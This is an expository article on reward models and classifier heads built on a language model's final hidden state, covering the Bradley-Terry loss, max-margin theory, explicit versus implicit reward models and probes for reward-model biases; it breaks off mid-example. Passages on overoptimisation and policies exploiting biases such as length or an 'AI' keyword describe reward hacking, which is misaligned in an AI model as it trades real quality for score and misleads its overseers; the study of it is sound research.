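# Reward models and classifier heads built on a language model's final hidden state

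## How a head turns a hidden state into a score

A reward model is a neural network that gives a text a number, usually an estimate of how much a person would like it as an answer to a prompt. Developers use these numbers to train chatbots in a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Safety classifiers, which estimate the probability that a text is harmful, and value functions, which estimate the further reward a half-finished response will receive, are built in almost the same way. To build any of these models, engineers take a trained language model and replace its output layer with a small trained function called the head, often a single linear layer. The head receives one vector from the language model, so it can respond only to information about the text that the vector contains.

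### From tokens to the final hidden state

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. For example, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) turned a version of GPT-2 into one of the earliest reward models of this type in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. That version has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and 36 layers, and it represents each input token as a vector of 1,280 numbers.

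An embedding matrix supplies the starting vector for each token. Every layer then changes that vector twice. An attention block brings in information from other positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block, a small network that handles each position separately, processes the result. Both blocks add their output to the vector instead of replacing it:

x ← x + attention(x)

x ← x + MLP(x)

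After 36 layers, the vector at each position is therefore the sum of the starting vector and 72 additions. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, an idea central to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). A final normalisation then scales the vector to a standard size and multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight. The result is the final hidden state, h.

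In ordinary use, the model multiplies h by the unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The dot product of a row with h is a logit, a raw score for that token as the next one in the text. The softmax function then converts all 50,257 logits into probabilities. GPT-2 uses the same weights for its unembedding and embedding matrices, according to Hugging Face's documentation.

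The normalisation's learned weights add nothing to what a linear head can compute because, as the interpretability group Bau Lab explains, one can fold them into the next linear layer. The rescaling, however, discards the vector's length, so the head can respond to the direction of the residual stream but not to its size.

### One weight vector in place of the output layer

Without the unembedding matrix, the model is a backbone: a network that turns text into hidden states and predicts nothing. A linear reward head adds a weight vector w, as long as h, and a constant b:

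r = w·h + b

For the GPT-2 model above, this replaces a matrix of about 64 million weights with 1,281 numbers. The vector w is called the reward direction. The score rises as h moves along w and does not change when h moves at right angles to it, so two texts can have very different hidden states and still get the same score.

A 500-token response has 500 final hidden states, and the head needs one. GPT-type models are causal, so each position attends only to itself and earlier positions. The state at token 200 can't contain any information about the 300 tokens after it. Only the last position has access to the whole text, so heads usually take h from there. Some heads instead average over positions or draw on several layers.

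"Last" means the last real token. To process texts of different lengths together, software adds padding to the shorter ones, and the head has to skip it. The reference code in Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* finds the right position by counting the real tokens and subtracting one, which works if the padding comes at the end. In 2026, Sun's *Fix left-padding token selection in `BioGptForSequenceClassification`* repaired a classifier in the Hugging Face library that used the same count on texts with padding at the start. The head had been reading an earlier token and returning wrong scores without an error message.

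In many implementations the last real token is a special end-of-sequence marker. *Sequence to Sequence Reward Modeling* (2024) defines the reward of a response as the number the model outputs at this marker, and describes it as sparse feedback because one number covers the entire response. Pretraining shaped the vector at this position to predict the next token, which doesn't guarantee that the vector contains a judgement of the whole response in a form that a dot product can extract.

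### The Bradley-Terry loss

Training the head requires labels, and people are bad at giving texts absolute grades. Ziegler and colleagues found in early experiments that labellers could not make consistent fine distinctions when asked for a number, so they had them choose the best of several responses instead. The standard way to learn scores from choices is a model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each item has a hidden positive strength p, and that item i beats item j with probability p_i / (p_i + p_j). If p = e^r, where r is the score, this becomes

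P(i beats j) = σ(r_i − r_j), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z).

The function σ is the sigmoid, which maps any number to a probability. Training maximises the likelihood of people's choices. For a single pair, this means minimising the Bradley-Terry loss, −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected), where log is the natural logarithm.

Suppose the backbone's hidden state has three coordinates. Let the head's weights be w = (0.5, −1, 2) and its bias b = 0, and let the final hidden states be (2, 1, 1) for the preferred response and (1, 1, 0.5) for the rejected one.

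- The preferred response scores 0.5×2 − 1×1 + 2×1 = 2.
- The rejected response scores 0.5×1 − 1×1 + 2×0.5 = 0.5.
- The difference is 1.5, so the model gives the human choice a probability of σ(1.5) ≈ 0.82.
- The loss is −log 0.82 ≈ 0.20.

If the labeller had chosen the other response, the loss would have been 1.70, and the gradient on the weights would have been much larger. The second coordinate has a sizeable weight, but it doesn't affect the difference between the scores because both responses have the same value there.

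The constant b drops out too, and so does any amount that depends only on the prompt, because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. The loss therefore doesn't set a zero point, and it doesn't directly train the model to score responses to different prompts on a common scale, such as a poem and an answer about taxes. Developers set the zero point by hand afterwards. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020) shifted the scores so that human-written reference summaries averaged zero, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) did the same with answers its labellers had written.

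Labellers' choices are noisy. In Ouyang and colleagues' project, the labellers who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Reward models predicted the preferences of labellers in their training set with 72.4% accuracy, and those of labellers outside it with 69.6%. With agreement and accuracy this low, a head could learn many patterns in how people label that have little to do with the quality of the text.

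### Reward heads, value heads and classifier heads

The same linear layer can do different jobs, depending on the training signal and the positions at which it operates.

| Head | Output | Usual training signal | Token positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward head | One number for the whole response, with no fixed range | Bradley-Terry loss on pairs of responses to the same prompt | Last real token |
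| Value head | Expected future reward from this point in the text | Regression to the rewards that sampled responses went on to earn | Every token of the response |
| Classifier head | Probability of a class such as "harmful" | Cross-entropy loss on texts with labels | Usually the last real token, in some designs every token |

A classifier head with two classes applies the sigmoid to the score of a single text, whereas Bradley-Terry applies it to the difference between two scores. With the numbers from the example, the two texts would get probabilities of 0.88 and 0.62. Setting b to −1 would lower these to 0.73 and 0.38, moving the second text below a threshold of 0.5. The same change in a reward head would not affect any comparison.

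Some models called reward models are classifier heads by the table's definition. Lambert describes two kinds. Outcome reward models estimate at every token whether a solution, for example to a maths problem, will turn out correct, and process reward models grade each step of the reasoning. An outcome reward model is even harder to distinguish from a value head, because the two can have identical architecture. They differ in training, since the outcome model learns from fixed labels and the value head learns from responses that the policy (the language model in training) keeps producing. Value heads often begin as copies of reward models, as they did in Stiennon and colleagues' and Ouyang and colleagues' work.

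A head can also be smaller than a linear layer. The first well-known verifier for school maths problems, from 2021, kept the unembedding matrix and added two parameters, a gain and a bias, which acted on the logits.

### Frozen and trained backbones

Engineers can train a head with the backbone frozen or train both together. The two approaches behave quite differently, even though the architecture is the same.

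When the backbone is frozen, training changes only the head. In the worked example, the vectors (2, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 0.5) stay fixed, and training can change only the direction and length of w. The head can use only the information that pretraining left in the final hidden state. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024) describes a reward model of this type, in which a small MLP takes the last-layer vector of Google's Gemini Nano as input and training fits only the MLP's parameters. This takes little compute, since the large model needs to process each text only once and engineers can store the vectors.

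When the backbone is also trained, the error signal passes through w into every layer below. Training can then change the two vectors as well as w, and can bring into the final hidden state information that the pretrained model held only in its middle layers or did not compute at all. *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment* (2025) presents this as the standard form, in which all parameters of the head and backbone are learnable.

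This difference limits what one can infer from an experiment. Suppose a linear classifier on a frozen model finds some property of a text more easily at layer 20 than at layer 36. That is good evidence about the frozen model, but much weaker evidence about a reward model whose 36 layers were all trained on preferences, because that training could change the layers to carry the property upwards and would have reduced the loss by doing so. Similarly, if a fully trained reward model works well at its last layer, that does not show that the last layer was a good place to look before training.

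### Where the design came from

This method predates reward models for language. In 2018, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues used it in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, the paper that introduced the first GPT, to adapt one pretrained model to many classification tasks. They fed the last block's activation at the last token into a new linear layer and fine-tuned the whole model. The only other new parameters were embeddings for a few separator tokens. The resulting models beat the best earlier results on 9 of 12 tasks.

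Ziegler and colleagues built their reward model by adding a randomly initialised linear head to GPT-2's final embedding output. Their labellers chose among four responses, so the loss was a softmax over four scores, which reduces to Bradley-Terry when there are two. Stiennon and colleagues instead collected about 65,000 pairwise comparisons of summaries and put the same kind of head on models with up to 6.7 billion parameters. People preferred summaries from their 1.3-billion-parameter policy to human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times as large trained only on examples.

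Ouyang and colleagues applied the design to general instructions to train InstructGPT. Their labellers ranked between four and nine responses at a time, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. When the team shuffled these pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, so they put all pairs from one prompt into the same training step. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters even for a policy with 175 billion, partly because training a reward model as large as the policy could be unstable.

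The design has changed little since. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, describes the reward model as a linear transformation of a representation of the prompt and response. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey, describes a transformer with a scalar head and the Bradley-Terry loss as the common choice. The September 2026 edition of Lambert's textbook still treats a small linear head on the language model as the default. The main alternative is a generative reward model, which has no scoring head. Instead, developers prompt a language model to write out a verdict. Lambert judges that these models tend to score lower than ordinary reward models on tests of reward models.

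New projects also use the default design. In *CRISP*, Yuan, Ye and colleagues (2026) built reward models for culturally appropriate behaviour from two Qwen3 models, with a linear head on the last non-padding token, the Bradley-Terry loss and a fully trained backbone. They tested these models by best-of-N selection, which samples N responses and keeps the one with the highest score. With 16 samples, the responses that their 4-billion-parameter model picked averaged 3.92 out of 5 on the team's own benchmark, compared with 3.83 for those picked by a general 70-billion-parameter reward model and 3.60 for random choice. A small reward model of the standard design can therefore work very well on a task that matches its training data.

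### What the design leaves open

The loss favours a head that relies on any feature of h that separates preferred from rejected responses in the training data, including spurious features, which predict the label without being what the label is meant to measure. Ziegler and colleagues saw a similar problem early on. Their summarisation models learned to copy whole sentences from the source, and labellers liked the results. The team suspected that some labellers were treating copied text as a quick sign of accuracy.

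A policy in training searches for responses with a high score r. Overoptimisation occurs when r keeps rising past some point while the true quality of the responses falls. Yuan and colleagues report a result that resembles this. When they trained a 4-billion-parameter policy against a general-purpose reward model, its result on their own benchmark rose from 3.27 to 3.52, but its result on a second benchmark, of cultural behaviour, fell from 56.2 to 24.0. Training against their specialised reward model raised the second result slightly, to 57.6. The two reward models had different training data, so the comparison does not show that the head or the hidden state it reads caused the fall.

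The reasons for building a reward model on a pretrained language model don't establish that the head should read the last layer. Ziegler and colleagues started from a language model because a reward model needs to understand language, which supports using the backbone but not its last layer in particular. Radford and colleagues found that every pretrained layer they transferred to a new task helped, with a gain of up to 9% for the full stack on one test of inference between sentences. But they varied how many layers to keep, not which layer or layers the head should read.

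## Theory of what training teaches a linear head

When several features separate the preferred responses from the rejected ones, the geometry of the hidden states largely determines which features a head learns to use. If the backbone is frozen, one can work this out by hand.

### One training step

Take a training pair with final hidden states h⁺ for the preferred response and h⁻ for the rejected one. The gradient of the Bradley-Terry loss with respect to w is −g(h⁺ − h⁻), where g = σ(r⁻ − r⁺) is the probability that the model currently gives to the wrong choice. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η therefore changes the weights like this:

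w ← w + ηg(h⁺ − h⁻)

The score of any other text is w·h_new + b, so the same step changes that score by

Δr_new = ηg × h_new·(h⁺ − h⁻)

*Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) starts from this equation. The words of the new text affect the result only through h_new.

In the worked example from the previous section, the hidden states were (2, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 0.5), which differ by (1, 0, 0.5), and g was about 0.18. With a learning rate of 0.1, the step raises the score of a new text at (3, −1, 0) by about 0.05 and lowers the score of a new text at (−1, 2, 1) by about 0.01, even if neither text shares any words with the training pair.

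The goal is usually to rank two new responses, a and b, to the same prompt. The step changes the gap between their scores by ηg(h_a − h_b)·(h⁺ − h⁻), so a's score rises relative to b's if a differs from b in roughly the way the preferred response differed from the rejected one. After many steps, w is its starting value plus a weighted sum of all the training differences. Training therefore does not change w in any direction orthogonal to all of these differences.

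Some pairs contribute far more to this sum than others. *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai et al., 2025) points out that the gradient on w has length g‖h⁺ − h⁻‖, the model's error times the distance between the two hidden states. Two solutions to a coding problem that differ by one fatal bug may have almost the same hidden state, so the pair barely changes the head even if the head ranks the solutions wrongly. A refusal and a harmful answer are far apart, so that pair changes the head a lot. On RewardBench, a standard set of preference pairs for testing reward models, the reasoning pairs were closest together and produced the weakest gradients.

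Xie and colleagues divided each pair's loss by the pair's distance relative to a running average. Across two language models and two training sets, accuracy on the reasoning pairs rose by 3 to 8 percentage points. Results on other kinds of pairs were mixed, and in one of the four combinations accuracy on ordinary chat fell by about 2 points. The gain on reasoning is good evidence that distance had been distorting what these models learned.

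### The max-margin separator

If one weight vector ranks every training pair correctly, usually many others do too, and they can rank new texts differently. Vardi's survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) notes that, for linear classifiers in general, some directions that fit the training data generalise well and others don't.

Gradient descent picks out one of them. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that w converges in direction to the max-margin separator, which is the shortest vector that satisfies

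w·(h⁺ − h⁻) ≥ 1 for every training pair.

This is the direction that separates the worst-separated pair as much as possible. The theorem is about logistic regression, but it applies directly to a Bradley-Terry head on a frozen backbone, because training such a head is logistic regression on the differences h⁺ − h⁻.

The loss never reaches zero, so w keeps growing. As it grows, g shrinks exponentially with each pair's gap, and soon the pairs with the smallest gaps supply almost all of the gradient. The final direction is therefore a weighted sum of only those pairs' differences. Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, showed that this holds for a large family of losses that fall off faster than any polynomial, including the logistic loss, but fails for losses with heavier tails.

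The max-margin separator is only a guide to what a real head learns, for three reasons. First, convergence is very slow. After t steps the loss falls like 1/t, but the distance to the max-margin direction falls only like 1/log t, so going from a thousand steps to a million roughly halves that distance. Second, the theorem covers plain gradient descent, and Soudry and colleagues warn that adaptive optimisers such as Adam, which Razin and colleagues used in their experiments, lead to a different bias. Third, the data must be separable, and a head on a frozen model, with a few thousand weights, is unlikely to fit tens of thousands of comparisons by labellers who often disagree. When the data aren't separable, w settles at a finite value and the head ranks some pairs wrongly. None of these limits affects the formula for a single step.

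### Implicit reward models

One can also get a score from a language model without adding a head. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method from 2023, trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The trained policy then defines a score of its own:

r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the trained model gives to response y after prompt x, π_ref is the model before training, and β is a constant. Razin and colleagues call this an implicit reward model, and they call a model with a head an explicit reward model. Earlier researchers had found that implicit models tend to be less accurate than explicit ones on new data, even though both can use the same backbone, preference pairs and Bradley-Terry loss.

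The single-step calculation suggests why. For an implicit model with a frozen backbone, training changes the unembedding matrix, and the effect on a new response is a sum over pairs of positions, one in the new response and one in a training response. Each term is the similarity of the two hidden states multiplied by a coefficient between −2 and 2 that depends on the tokens at the two positions. The coefficient is positive when the tokens match, so a new response that resembles the preferred one scores higher, as it would with a head. When the tokens differ, the coefficient can be negative. This is most likely when each token would have been plausible in the other's place, as with synonyms, so training a model to prefer "yes" can lower the score of "certainly".

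Razin and colleagues' Theorem 2 turns this into a strict result for a very simple case. It assumes that

- the hidden states are fixed, so that training changes only the head or the unembedding matrix;
- every response is a single token;
- both models are able to rank all the training pairs correctly.

The test responses are tokens that never appear as responses in training. Under gradient descent with a small enough learning rate, both models fit the training set perfectly. The implicit model still gets exactly 50% on the test pairs, however long it trains and however good the hidden states are. This is because the gradient on a token's row of the unembedding matrix is zero unless that token was a training response, so the scores of two unseen tokens stay equal. After enough training, the explicit model correctly ranks every test pair that the max-margin separator ranks correctly.

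The theorem's guarantee for the head holds only if the max-margin separator ranks the test pairs well. The theorem proves that a head can generalise to new words when the backbone places texts with similar meanings close together, but it doesn't establish how often backbones do this.

### Experiments on paraphrases and new domains

Razin and colleagues first tested this on a simple task. The prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The preferred responses, written by hand, expressed agreement, and the rejected ones expressed disagreement. The team trained both kinds of reward model from four small language models, then replaced the responses with paraphrases, such as "absolutely" where the training data had "yes" or "sure".

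Both kinds of model scored 100% on the original wording. On the paraphrases, the explicit models still scored 100%, but the implicit models scored 2.2% on training prompts and 1.9% on new ones. Guessing would give 50%, so the implicit models had learned to rank the paraphrases backwards, as expected from the negative coefficients. The max-margin account also did well. Its separator, computed from the language models' hidden states before any reward training, ranked all paraphrased pairs correctly for the instruction-tuned models and about 97% for the others.

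For a more realistic test, the team trained reward models from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, updating all the parameters, including those in the backbone. They used either 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a general chat dataset, or 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, a dataset of maths solutions. The table gives average accuracy over the six models.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit (linear head) | Implicit |
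|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback, new examples | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | The same examples, paraphrased or translated into French or Spanish | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | RewardMATH, new examples | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | RewardBench maths | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Explicit models, which use heads, do better than implicit models when the wording changes but the subject stays the same, although translating the responses into French still lowered their scores by about 11 points. They lose this advantage when the subject changes. After training on chat, the explicit models scored only 51.3% on RewardBench's maths pairs, barely better than guessing, while the implicit models scored 73.7%. The implicit models also did better on code after either kind of training.

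The table's largest gap, 98.8% against 51.5%, is harder to interpret than the paraphrase results. Razin and colleagues treat the shift from RewardMATH to RewardBench's maths pairs as a change of wording, but the two datasets were built separately and may differ in other ways.

Results on *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether reward models can adapt to diverse preferences, are consistent with the overall pattern. On one of its measures, an implicit model built on Llama 3.1 8B averaged 55.4, compared with 68.0 for Skywork-Reward-V2, an explicit model built on the same language model. The two had different training data, however, so this is weak evidence about the head itself.

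### Is generation the problem?

Some researchers suggested a different explanation for the gap. Implicit models may do badly because they have to learn to produce correct solutions, which is often harder than checking them, and a head only has to check. An implicit model's score is a probability of writing the response, so raising the score of correct solutions means making the model more likely to produce them.

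Razin and colleagues show that this doesn't follow. They multiply the original model's probability of every correct response by e^(δ/β), then rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. The new model's implicit score for every correct response is higher than for every incorrect response by exactly δ, so it distinguishes them perfectly. But its chance of producing a correct response grows by a factor of at most e^(δ/β). If δ = β and the original model answers correctly once in a billion attempts, the new model answers correctly fewer than three times in a billion.

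They confirmed this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. These routes are easy to check but very hard to find in large networks. An implicit model trained on networks of ten points distinguished valid routes from invalid ones with 99.3% accuracy, compared with 98.0% for a model with a head, but none of the routes it generated were valid.

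The team also ruled out two smaller differences between the designs as explanations, at least for Llama 3.1 8B. A head applied to the average of all the response's hidden states behaved much like one applied to only the last, and removing π_ref from the implicit score didn't help the implicit model. These results make their token-based account more convincing, but they expect that other factors also matter, since the account doesn't explain why implicit models sometimes do better on new subjects.

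### A two-feature example

The property that helps a head with paraphrases can also make it rely on the wrong feature. Suppose the final hidden state has two coordinates, one for content quality and one for length. In every training pair, the preferred response is slightly better and much longer, so h⁺ − h⁻ = (0.2, 1.0).

With only one distinct difference, the max-margin separator is that difference divided by its squared length, 1.04:

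w = (0.2, 1.0) / 1.04 ≈ (0.19, 0.96)

This head ranks every training pair correctly. Of the gap of 1 between the two scores, content supplies 0.04 and length 0.96. Now compare two new responses, where one is better by the usual amount but shorter. The difference is (0.2, −1.0), and the gap is

0.19 × 0.2 − 0.96 × 1.0 ≈ −0.92

The head gives the better response a lower score than the worse one. More training on the same data increases its confidence in this wrong ranking, because w grows while keeping its direction.

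Content and length predicted the labels equally well here, but length determined the ranking because the backbone stored it on a larger scale. If the backbone had stored length on a smaller scale, so that the training difference was (0.2, 0.1), the separator would be (4, 2), and the better but shorter response would score 0.6 higher. The information in the hidden state would be the same in both cases. A feature's scale affects the score twice, because training gives a larger feature a larger weight and the head then multiplies that weight by the feature.

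A large feature must also point the same way in most pairs to have much influence on w. If longer responses won only half the time, the length terms would largely cancel in the sum that makes up w. This suggests reducing the influence of length by adding pairs in which the shorter response is better. If the training set contains both (0.2, 1.0) and (0.2, −1.0), the max-margin separator is (5, 0), which gives length no weight.

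But the head may take a long time to get there. If only one pair in ten is of the new kind, the first step from zero weights goes in the direction (0.2, 0.8), which still ranks those pairs wrongly. The new pairs gain influence only as the easy pairs' gradients shrink during training, and developers often stop after a few passes through the data.

Real hidden states have thousands of coordinates, and few correspond neatly to one property, so the example illustrates a mechanism but not how strong it is in practice. But researchers have measured a bias towards length in trained reward models.

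### Training the backbone as well

Razin and colleagues note that if the backbone trains too, the formula for a single step still holds, but with extra terms that depend on the network's architecture and are hard to interpret. They argue from experiments that these terms don't undo the effect, since the results still matched the predictions when every parameter was trained. This reasonably supports the comparison between explicit and implicit models. It is less clear whether it supports the two-feature example, which they didn't test.

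The loss gradient pushes the backbone to move h⁺ along w and h⁻ in the opposite direction. If w points mostly along length, the backbone could respond by exaggerating length. It could also compute the quality of the content more accurately and add the result along w, after which that direction would no longer represent length. So training the backbone can, in principle, fix the reliance on length. But the gradient is proportional to g, the model's remaining error. Once length separates the training pairs, g is close to zero, and the backbone gets little further training signal to learn about content.

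A randomly initialised head, like that of Ziegler and colleagues, starts with w pointing in an arbitrary direction, and the backbone's earliest updates push hidden states along it. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) argued in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* that such updates can damage what the backbone learned in pretraining.

A version of their toy example shows how. Suppose the right answer is x₁ + x₂, and the pretrained backbone computes a single feature, b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, with b₁ = b₂ = 1. The head multiplies this feature by v. Every training example has x₂ = 0.

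- If the backbone is frozen, training finds v = 1, which is right for every input.
- If both parts train and v starts at 0, the gradient changes v and b₁ but never b₂. With small steps, training ends at v ≈ 0.79 and b₁ ≈ 1.27. Their product is 1, so the training examples come out right, but an input with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1 gets 0.79 instead of 1.

The head has adapted to a feature that changed for familiar inputs and stayed the same for unfamiliar ones. Kumar and colleagues proved a general version of this for two-layer linear networks with good pretrained features. They showed that the error on unfamiliar inputs has a lower bound that grows with the distance between the initial head and the ideal one. The bound holds throughout training, so stopping early doesn't avoid it.

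They then tested image classifiers. On data like the training set, training the whole network gave an average accuracy of 85.1%, compared with 82.9% for training only the head. On ten sets of images from other sources, training only the head did better, averaging 66.2% compared with 59.3% for the whole network. Training the head first and then the whole network gave the best results on both, 85.7% and 68.9%. Training the whole network did beat training only the head on the two sets that most closely resembled the training data, which fits the theory.

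This work predates most research on reward models for chatbots, and it used images and squared-error loss, which are quite different from preference pairs. Later researchers have still used the idea to motivate regularisers for reward models. However, a random head doesn't seem to be the main reason Razin and colleagues' explicit models did so badly on maths after training on chat. Training may disturb a model with a new head more than an implicit model, which keeps its pretrained output layer. But the team also trained models that answer "Yes" or "No" when asked whether a response is good, and took the probability of "Yes" as the score. Those models keep the pretrained output layer too, and they scored 49.7% on the same maths pairs, no better than the models with a new head.

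## Input-output tests of finished reward models

The two-feature example shows how a head can come to score length instead of quality. Changing the text and observing the score is the most direct way to find out which features a finished reward model depends on. Anyone who can run the model can do this without seeing its training data or hidden states.

### Scoring every one-token answer

Most tests of this kind look for a suspected bias, such as overrating long answers, so they miss biases that nobody suspected. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) instead reports reward models' scores for every possible one-token answer to the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" This takes one run per token in the vocabulary, which is about 128,000 runs for a model built on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for one built on Google's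 Gemma 2.

The team tested ten open reward models from the RewardBench leaderboard. Nine were in the top twenty and had 3 to 27 billion parameters, and the tenth was the best model with 2 billion. Four were built on Gemma 2 and six on models from the Llama 3 family.

Two models from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, produced very different rankings. The Gemma-based one put "LOVE" first, at 4.56, followed by "felicity". It also gave a high score to "sonder", a word coined in 2012 for the realisation that every stranger's life is as vivid as one's own. It gave its lowest scores, around −9.6, to slurs and words for rape and murder. The Llama-based one put "freedom" first, at 3.36, with "LOVE" close behind and "opportunity" and "discovery" a little lower. It gave its lowest score, −11.43, to ".assertFalse", a fragment of code, and its next lowest, −11.31, to "homosexuals".

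Christian and colleagues suspect that words for minority groups get low scores because they often appear in the unsafe, rejected examples in the training data. This is plausible, since a head learns from the differences between preferred and rejected responses, but developers document their training data too poorly for outsiders to check.

The team also compared the models with more than 12,000 users of a website who had chosen between two Wikipedia topics at a time. Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.29 between models and people and 0.55 between pairs of models. Among more than 7,000 topics, "Black people" ranked about 203rd for the website's users and 6,591st on average for the models. The users weren't a representative sample, and they saw pictures that the models didn't. These limitations could explain much of the general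 disagreement, but probably not a difference of more than 6,000 places for one group.

### Framing and word frequency

The team repeated the test with prompts about "the best thing ever" and "the worst thing ever". Many tokens scored low on both prompts, and a few, such as "sonder", "depends" and "impossible", scored high on both. If the reward model placed words on a single scale from bad to good, one ranking would instead be roughly the reverse of the other. The result is reasonable for a model that scores answers, because a fragment of code, for example, answers neither question.

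The prompt also changed which words the models distinguished best. The team used word lists that experts had graded for emotional tone. On the "best" prompt, scores changed more steeply with tone among positive words than among negative ones in nine of the ten models. On the "worst" prompt, scores changed more steeply among negative words, but in only five models. Christian and colleagues worry that developers, who ask labellers which response is better, not which is worse, may be training reward models that distinguish poorly between bad responses. Their evidence is indirect, since they varied the question put to the model, not the one put to labellers.

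Common English words also tended to score higher. This relationship was statistically significant in all ten models for "best", eight for "greatest" and seven for "worst". Positive words are more common in English, so the team then controlled for tone, after which the relationship was significant in two, five and eight models, respectively. The team suggests that the backbone's learned word probabilities carry over into the reward. But people may also prefer a common word to an obscure one as an answer, so some of this effect could correctly reflect human preferences.

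In practice, reward models score answers much longer than one token. To test longer answers, the team used a search method that swaps tokens according to the gradient of the score, which requires access to the weights. On the original prompt, the search found that the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model gave "** LIFE." a score of 9.45, about twice that of the best single token. The asterisks are Markdown for bold type.

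### Where a bias comes from

If a reward model overrates common words, its scores alone can't show why. The preference data may have favoured those words, the pretrained backbone may represent word frequency with a large magnitude, or the head may have learned too large a weight for it. Doubling a coordinate of the final hidden state and halving the head's weight for that coordinate leaves every text's score unchanged. No input-output test could therefore distinguish the modified model from the original, although their backbones and heads both differ.

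To find the cause, researchers have to look inside the model or retrain it with one factor changed. The 2025 study did neither, so its evidence about backbones is only suggestive. Backbone alone accounted for about 27% of the variation in how similar two models' rankings were. But when the team added the models' positions on RewardBench to the regression, position had a coefficient of 0.69 and backbone only 0.05.

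### Values inherited from the backbone

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) provided much better evidence in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They used the same ten reward models to score two groups of words from a psychological dictionary on 54 prompts, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. Agency words, such as "freedom" and "success", concern individual goals, while communion words, such as "love" and "family", concern relationships.

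On the "best" prompts, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed on the "worst" prompts. The effect was medium-sized, with a Cohen's d (the difference between two averages in standard deviations) of 0.40 to 0.43. Both families scored communion words highly, so the difference is one of degree. The ten highest-scoring tokens included an average of 5 communion words and no agency words for Gemma, compared with 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for Llama.

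The team then compared the probabilities that two language models with no reward head, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, gave to 82 of these nouns as the next token, and found the same split. It appeared in both the instruction-tuned and the pretrained-only versions, so it arises before any preference training.

Finally, they trained their own reward models from the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma and Llama, using the same preference pairs, settings and Bradley-Terry loss for each. The gap between the two was widest at the first checkpoint, after 1,000 steps. It narrowed until about a third of the way through training and then stayed roughly constant. In runs with different amounts of data, reducing the gap substantially took about 100,000 pairs or more, and the source of the pairs made little difference. A reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 favoured communion words even more than the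 Gemma model did, and the gap between it and the Llama model remained even with the most data.

This is strong evidence that a reward head reads a representation whose values partly predate the preference data. Few preference pairs bear on whether freedom is better than love, so the theory of the single training step suggests that training may leave that ranking largely determined by the geometry of the pretrained hidden states. The experiment didn't test this explanation. It also used LoRA, which trains small additions to the weight matrices while keeping the original matrices fixed, and so may preserve more of the backbone than full training would. Llama and Gemma differ in size and architecture as well as in their pretraining text, so one can't tell which of these produced the difference.

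### Paired edits and what they miss

Testing every token finds unexpected biases but covers only very short answers. For full responses, researchers usually compare two versions that differ in one feature, and some now use language models to choose the feature. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) used a language model to propose and refine possible biases, and found, among other things, that a leading reward model often favoured responses with redundant spaces. *RewardExplainer* (2026) also generates candidate explanations, but keeps one as a possible bias only if edits in both directions change the score and the reward model's choice conflicts with a human's.

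Even a careful paired test can miss a bias that matters in use. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) tested reward models for a bias towards the keyword "AI". For each of 1,000 prompts, GPT-4.1-mini wrote two answers with similar content, one with the keyword and one without. The paper's own reward model scored the answer with the keyword higher 76.9% of the time. Four reward models from other developers more often scored the answer without it higher, so they appeared not to have the bias. But in best-of-N selection, all four gave higher average scores to the responses with the bias.

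These results can both be right, because the paired test changes little besides the keyword, whereas in a policy's own samples the keyword can occur with other features that raise the score. A reward model's effect on a policy therefore depends on how features correlate in that policy's responses, which a fixed test set doesn't measure.

### Reward bias substitution

This matters most when developers try to remove a bias. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, argue that a correction for one feature can push a policy towards another. They study corrections that estimate how strongly the score depends on a feature across a test set and then subtract that part:

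corrected score = score − (estimated weight of length) × length

The corrected score has zero dependence on length on the test set by construction. But a policy trained on that score produces different responses, and features may correlate differently in those responses.

In a small example in the style of their proof, each response has a length and an expressed confidence. Both are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1 under the starting policy. The reward is c₁ × length + c₂ × confidence, with c = (1, 0.5). Training usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. If that penalty has strength 1, the trained policy's average response is Σc, where Σ is the starting policy's covariance matrix. Correcting for length changes c to (0, 0.5).

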